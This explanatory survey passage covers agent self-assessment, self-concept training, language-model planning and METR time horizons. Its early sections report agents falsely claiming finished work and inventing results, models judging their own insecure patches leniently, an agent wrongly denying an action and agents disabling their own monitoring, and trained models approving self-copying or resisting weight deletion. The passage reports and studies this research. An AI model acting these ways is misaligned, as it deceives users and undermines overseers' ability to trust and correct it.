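Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found a similar problem on practical work. They altered terminal tasks to make them impossible to complete properly, for instance by asking GPT-5.5 to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%). A correct response meant formally abandoning the task for the right reason without inventing a result. The 44-percentage-point gap therefore includes several kinds of mistake, some of which may only be failures to follow the procedure for giving up.

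Chen and colleagues then searched for a better harness without changing the model. The rate of correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the tasks they used in the search. In a separate experiment with customer requests to a simulated shop, the harness chosen this way did no better on new impossible requests, and the share of feasible requests it completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

They also had to check who wrote each notice of abandonment. In one condition the harness wrote it, which would have earned the agent credit on 53 of the 64 terminal tasks. When they counted only notices written by the agent, its score was zero.

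### Rating one's own work

Developers often have the same model write code and then review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of patches and other actions, and varied where the action appeared:

- **Baseline:** it appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
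- **Same turn:** the model produces it and rates it in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** it appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches distinguished correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. In the latter two conditions, the model mostly raised its ratings of incorrect patches. In another experiment, planted comments had led models to write insecure code. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own. The largest shifts came in a simulated office, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help.

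The model's blind spots can't explain the drop in Khullar and colleagues' study, because the same model also reviewed the same patch in the baseline. But the baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewers also saw patches from their own model in a fresh context, and their AUROC was at most 0.58. The problems in that study were harder and came from a different collection, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other work.

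Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The models therefore seem to react to something in their own text, even though models do barely better than chance when asked whether a single earlier turn is theirs. People's feeling of agency can also differ from their judgement of agency. Nobody has yet identified the cue that affects the models' ratings.

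A preference for their own work doesn't explain agents' overconfidence in general. In a further test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave higher estimates of success to patches from its own model, but Gemini 3 Pro also gave higher estimates to GPT's patches. Both were overconfident about patches from either source.

Changing the reviewer's instructions helped more. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One reviewer had given a one-line fix 85% because it followed the existing pattern. A reviewer looking for bugs gave the same fix 25%, after finding that a later function would still drop the new field. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, while GPT lowered all its estimates by about the same amount.

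### False reports of finished work

Agents also write reports without being asked for a rating, and users may rely on them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects false claims from such reports, 235 of which (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the task required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. The agent treated two passed tests as proof that it had done everything the user asked, and announced "All tasks complete". However, its code stopped before creating the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key.

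Agents can also claim success when they have made no measurable progress. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents in simulated physical environments, these cases made up 65% to 88% of false claims of success, depending on the model.

False claims of success are common among failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that operate simulated personal apps, where a database shows what really happened. Among designs in which the agent explicitly signals completion, 75.8% of failures included a false signal of success. This is partly a result of the design, since an agent that normally ends its run by declaring the task complete will make a false claim whenever it fails without noticing. On a different set of tasks, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

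Agents sometimes report success even when they can see that an action failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), which tested six models on visible tool failures, 22.8% of responses claimed success and 28.3% contained invented details. In the three models tested first, the rate of false success was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when it was neutral. The tasks also differed between these conditions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but the models could report a failure when nothing pushed them towards another answer.

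*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that post-training may cause agents to overclaim. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that looks finished, it may score an honest report of partial work lower than a false report of complete work. Overclaiming could also arise if the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Training would then equally reward finishing the task and saying that it is finished, and the difference would show only later, when finishing takes more effort. The study didn't test either explanation, but it cites OpenAI's account of its model o3, which attributes the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

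OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had wrongly denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Training a model to see itself as an agent

A report such as "I changed the file" also depends on what the model takes "I" to mean. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on different meanings of "I". In the Agent version, "I" meant the model's weights (its trained parameters) together with the tools, access and memory it acts through. Losing some tools would diminish this self, and losing every copy of the weights would end it. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version described only identity, with no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

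Hao and Ho then asked the models to choose what to do in hypothetical situations. The table shows the percentage of the time that three of the models made each choice, before and after the Agent training. A deployment is a model running with its context and goals, and the operator is whoever runs the system.

| Choice | gpt-oss-120b | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that an identical deployment is itself | 0 → 83 | 0 → 100 | 2 → 86 |
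| Approves making a copy of itself that isn't needed | 3 → 94 | 0 → 9 | 0 → 81 |
| Trains its successor to follow the operator | 81 → 46 | 98 → 50 | 100 → 68 |
| Refuses to let its weights be deleted | 56 → 20 | 47 → 53 | 64 → 19 |

The clearest change after the training was that the models counted copies as themselves. Muse's approval of being replaced by an identical deployment rose from 16% to 94%, while its approval of an unrelated replacement fell from 93% to 9%. The training didn't make the models more protective in general. Averaged over all five, refusals to have the weights deleted fell from 53% to 45%, and the models chose to keep their tools slightly less often.

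Most of this isn't specific to models that see themselves as agents. Models trained to identify with their weights, goals or preferences also came to accept copies as themselves and approved copying more often. Models trained to identify with the process currently running never accepted a copy as themselves, and the rate at which they refused to have that process terminated rose by 52 percentage points.

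The shift away from the operator would matter if it carried over to real decisions, but these models had no tools and only chose between written options. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, and in their scenarios they never asked a model which events it had caused. A model that counts its tools as part of itself might claim a tool's results as its own, or it might check them more carefully before reporting success. No one has tested either possibility yet.

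## Can language models plan?

An agent can misjudge its own work and still plan well. Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, test planning ability with tasks defined precisely enough for a program to check whether a plan would work.

### States, actions and goals

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) gives the standard definition of planning. A planning domain $D$ consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition function $\delta$, which gives the state $\delta(s, a)$ that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A planning problem adds a starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $G$. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ that produces the states $s_i = \delta(s_{i-1}, a_i)$ and ends with $s_n$ in $G$.

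In practice, a state is a list of the facts that are true at that moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it. It also has effects, which are the facts it adds to the list and the facts it deletes. If the preconditions hold, the next state is

$$\delta(s, a) = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. Suppose the list of facts at the start is "truck in Paris" and "package in Paris", and the goal is "package in London". Three actions are enough:

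| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package | truck in Paris, package in Paris | package in truck | package in Paris |
| Drive to London | truck in Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris |
| Unload the package | truck in London, package in truck | package in London | package in truck |

A program can check this plan without anyone judging whether it looks sensible. The program starts with the first list of facts. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions are on the list, then updates the list. After the last action, it checks that the goal is on the list. If the truck drove off before loading, the program would reject the plan at the second action, because "truck in Paris" would no longer be on the list.

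Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, but finding one can take far longer because 20 true-or-false facts allow more than a million states. Classical planners, programs built to find plans, search these states systematically.

The checker doesn't use the meaning of names such as "truck". If someone replaced every name in a task with a random string, the same plan would work after the same replacement. Researchers can therefore rename everything in a task to test how much a language model relies on the meaning of the words.

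### The case that language models can't plan

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT models on planning problems from several domains. The best model, GPT-4, produced a working plan about 12% of the time on average. It did better in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange three to five coloured blocks into a given stack, moving only blocks that have nothing on top of them. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 such problems when the prompt included one worked example.

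GPT-4's success rate on Blocksworld problems fell to 4.3% when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading words, and to 2% when they used random ones. Asking it to write down the state before and after each action raised its score only to 35.6% with ordinary names and 9% with misleading ones. The older GPT-3 reached about 20% after training on solved Blocksworld problems. The researchers concluded that the models mostly matched patterns and couldn't plan by themselves even in a simple domain.

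They also explained why people had thought otherwise. Planning means finding out which actions are available and what they do, then putting some of them in an order that works. Language models have picked up a lot of information about actions and their effects from their training text. A wedding plan or a recipe mostly tests that information, and readers tend to forgive mistakes in the order of the steps.

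A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the Blocksworld test with newer models. Every ordinary language model solved fewer than 5% of the problems with misleading names. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given the key for translating those names back into the ordinary ones. But o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings.

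OpenAI's o1-preview did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and gave a complete, and therefore wrong, plan for 54. It was also expensive, at about \$42 per 100 problems. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 ordinary problems on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

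### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model received the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model and planner solved.

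| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, so the verdict of 2023 clearly no longer holds for the strongest models. Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro plans *better* than the classical programs is harder to say, because its lead depends on the choice of domains:

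| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 38 | 23 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Transport: deliver packages with several vehicles | 30 | 27 | 33 |
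| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data from a planet | 16 | 14 | 31 |

Without Childsnack and Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156. Both domains have repetitive patterns of actions, which Corrêa and colleagues think suit language models particularly well. The models lag most in Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles with different jobs. Sokoban may be hard for them because a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out, so one bad push early in a plan makes the whole plan fail.

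Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift. One wrong step can invalidate the rest of a plan, so this is a great advance on models that failed with five blocks. The lift plan probably depended more on keeping track of the steps than on search, though, since a lift can fetch and deliver its passengers one after another. Gemini's written reasoning shows a similar shortcut in Blocksworld. It often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from scratch, even if parts of them were already in place. The extra moves don't lower its score, because the test accepts any valid plan. Classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

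### Random names and familiar puzzles

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Meaningful names therefore still help, but far less than in 2023, when GPT-4 lost almost all of its planning ability without them. Gemini compensated partly by reasoning for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini may also have recognised some of the puzzles. In its reasoning on the renamed tasks, it often identified the puzzle from its structure alone, and could then have used what it had read about that puzzle in training. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, though, because random names lowered its score by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. In Transport,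 it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Differences this small are uncertain with one attempt per task.

The language models also use far more computing resources than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. A classical planner is usually the better choice for a company that can describe its deliveries formally. A language model is more useful when nobody has written that description.

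### Why another study found much weaker planning

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) start from the view that language models remain unreliable planners. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, they gave a model 40 small Blocksworld problems and renamed more and more of the actions and facts. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more plans with malformed or impossible actions. These results could be mistaken for a rebuttal of those for Gemini and GPT-5.

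But that model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from an older generation, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, while Gemini's limit was 32 times as high. The other three models in the study were smaller, and none of the four solved any problems in a logistics domain. Debnath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test frontier models and make no claim about them.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The study of Qwen shows, more narrowly, that the new names caused the drop in success, because the renamed problems were otherwise identical. The exact size of the drop is less certain, since the same model solved only 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems in another of the paper's tests.

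### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In all these tests, a model could reason in writing, drafting a sequence of actions and correcting it. Whether models also plan internally, before they write anything, is a separate question. People who monitor an AI by reading its written reasoning would miss such a plan.

The best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity that represents "rabbit" was already present at the line break, which suggests that the model had a rhyme in mind before it started the second line, rather than looking for one at the end. When the researchers suppressed that pattern or inserted one for another word, the model often wrote a different line leading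 up to a different word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a strict definition. A model plans internally if it has a representation of a future word or idea that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later, at least two tokens ahead.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

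A future word can be readable from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but counting this way requires no plan. A model may also represent "Austin" while it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next regardless, so "Austin" hasn't affected what comes before it.

Their simplest test satisfies both conditions. A model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and to write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent "accountant" in some functional sense. Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed. Switching off the patterns for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, strengthening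 such patterns fivefold often corrected the error.

Evidence of planning was weaker in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and substituted another. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. But the words in between suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The model seemed to write most of the line without planning a particular ending, and to retrieve the sound it had to match only once it detected that the end was near. In a few cases it planned over a shorter span, such as choosing "night" just before writing "in the night".

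### Which models use the plan

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models rely on information about the rhyme at the line break, as Claude had. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations, and these worked well at the line break in the larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the new one in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the classifiers could predict the rhyme there. Those models instead used information from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

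Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that researchers could change the rhyme at the line break in the smaller Gemma2 9B, but not in the similar-sized Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. This shows that Gemma stores the rhyme before it starts the line and uses it later, but not that it chooses a particular word or builds the line around it, as backward planning requires.

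These plans are also very short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. These results, together with the earlier sign that Llama settles on a topic before it starts to answer, show that a model can prepare part of its output in advance, but they are not evidence of anything like a hidden 200-step delivery plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that internal planning is rare because pre-training penalizes poor preparation only slightly. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". When a model instead learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the wrong article. If they are right, training for agent work should encourage more internal planning, but their experiments didn't test this.

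### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

To plan the delivery, an agent has to know that driving to London leaves the truck in London. Knowledge of which actions lead to which states is called a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, under several assumptions, that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

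The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of it, and its rules never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would deliver the package 80% of the time, this agent must deliver it at least 72% of the time.

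The proof shows how to extract the world model by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose the road to London is sometimes closed, so that the drive succeeds 70% of the time. The agent can aim for more than $k$ of the next ten attempts to succeed, or for at most $k$ to succeed, and its first action shows which goal it chose. A competent agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less, and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7 or more. The value of $k$ at which it switches shows that the probability of success is around 0.7, even if the agent has never stated a probability.

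Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate obtained in this way. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501. So the longer the tasks an agent can manage, the more accurate its world model must be. This does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, because they need to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

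*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and, if $\delta$ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random. This brings the theorem closer to language models, which normally draw their words at random from a distribution. The paper also shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

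The theorem still doesn't prove that any particular language model has a world model. Nobody has shown that a language model meets the required standard on every goal up to a given length, and real offices and codebases don't follow fixed rules. However, in an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues extracted models that were accurate on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

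The theorem also does not show how an agent uses what it has learned. The information must be present in the agent's choices, but the agent might not use it to compare plans and might have no access to it when asked. Of the five requirements for a sense of agency, the theorem concerns only the first, predicting the effects of one's own actions.

### What the planning tests leave out

A classical planning problem states its goal exactly, but a user who writes "sort out my travel expenses" hasn't said what to do about the hotel bill that exceeds the limit. A checker can't help, because a plan can be valid for a goal the user didn't have. Corrêa and colleagues also gave credit only for valid plans, so their scores don't show whether the models would identify an impossible task.

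The problem also lists every relevant fact and every available action, so Gemini and GPT-5 didn't have to do the first of the two parts of planning that Valmeekam and colleagues described. An agent at work often has to discover what it can do, and some actions are useful only for the information they provide, like the expense agent's request to read the company's policy. But the agent can also act, look at the result and revise its plan instead of writing all 1,729 steps before taking the first, which makes some real tasks easier than their formal versions.

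Finally, only the planner's actions change anything in these tests. Nobody else moves the package or edits the file partway through, so a model can score full marks without having to tell its own effects from anyone else's.

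## How long a task can current agents complete?

Formal planning tests leave out much of what agents do at work, so researchers also measure the length of the tasks agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. By the best-known measure, the strongest public agents can now complete well-defined software tasks that would take a human expert about a week. Agents do worse when the result can't be checked automatically, and company data on everyday use point to much shorter tasks.

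METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
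2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. If four engineers need 1, 2, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which this chance is one half.

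Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes humans time $t$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. The number $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the right side equals $\beta \log_2(h/t)$.

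Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The task must therefore be $1.39 / 0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than 40 hours, which is about 8 hours, or one workday. On the same curve, the agent's 99% horizon would be about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

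A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have fewer things to look up. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Such a task would be very hard for an agent that loses track of its own changes.

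An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. On the original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows, in minutes, how the 50% horizons of five models changed.

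| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Confidence interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

People often quote these estimates without their intervals. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, introduces the subject with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Within the same month, the estimate rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes on the revised tasks, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12 hours.

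The revision lowered the estimates for the oldest retested models and raised those for the newest, so growth appeared faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and that since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

The new collection soon became too easy for models as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few tasks were still hard enough to be informative. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the collection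 nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

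At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is one week and its chance of success falls with task length as in the example above, its 80% horizon is about one working day.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. A working week falls between the two forecasts, although the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

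### When success takes judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, which involves choosing what is worth testing as well as writing the code.

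Training may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Software can test a patch within seconds, so a model can learn from huge numbers of programming attempts. But finding out whether a model's idea for a new research direction is any good may take months, and experts may still disagree.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, fits this explanation. Epoch found that AI had improved faster on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. AI companies have also deliberately concentrated on those two fields, so the finding doesn't prove that checkable answers caused the acceleration.

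Automatic tests can also make an agent look better than it is. METR found in other work that agents' performance drops substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A patch can pass every test and still be too untidy for a project to accept. The gap between coding and judgement therefore exists partly within coding, because tests don't check everything a colleague would want.

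### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The time horizon formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$, the same for every model, and fitted its shape to the data.

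Tasks that take people longer were harder for AI overall, but the curve relating difficulty to human completion time was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve was also more accurate than METR's formula at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to.

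This matters most for older models. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes lies in the flat part of the curve, so the first increases beyond it may have required less progress than the chart suggests. Above 30 minutes the curve is close to a straight line, which supports METR's scale for more recent models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also point out that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate of the time instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

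*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times could change the horizon estimates. METR's calculation treats those times as exact and leaves out failed human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because a task that half the engineers gave up on is harder than the times of the successful half suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

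The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Halving every human time would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. But an error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

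METR's time-horizon estimates can also change when it corrects its analysis or switches testing software. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. When METR moved the original tasks to a different testing system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were within the confidence intervals, but the drop in GPT-4o's average score across the tasks was statistically significant.

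*How to game the METR plot* suggests that AI companies may influence the results, even unintentionally. For much of 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so training on similar material could have raised a model's horizon without improving its other work as much. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth is based on six years of results and similar trends in other datasets, not on those few tasks. This is a good defence of the long-term trend, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one model more precise.

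### Cleaner than real work

Critics also argue that the tasks are unlike most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the chart in online posts, which often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR largely agrees about the tasks but rejects that reading of the chart. Its engineers have never seen the projects before, so its horizons describe what a new employee or a freelancer could do. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish the work sooner. METR also says that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because jobs usually involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its first study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential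 growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

These replies answer the charge that METR overstates its results, but they leave open how much its horizons differ from those for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference using data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated that on METR's scale, the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

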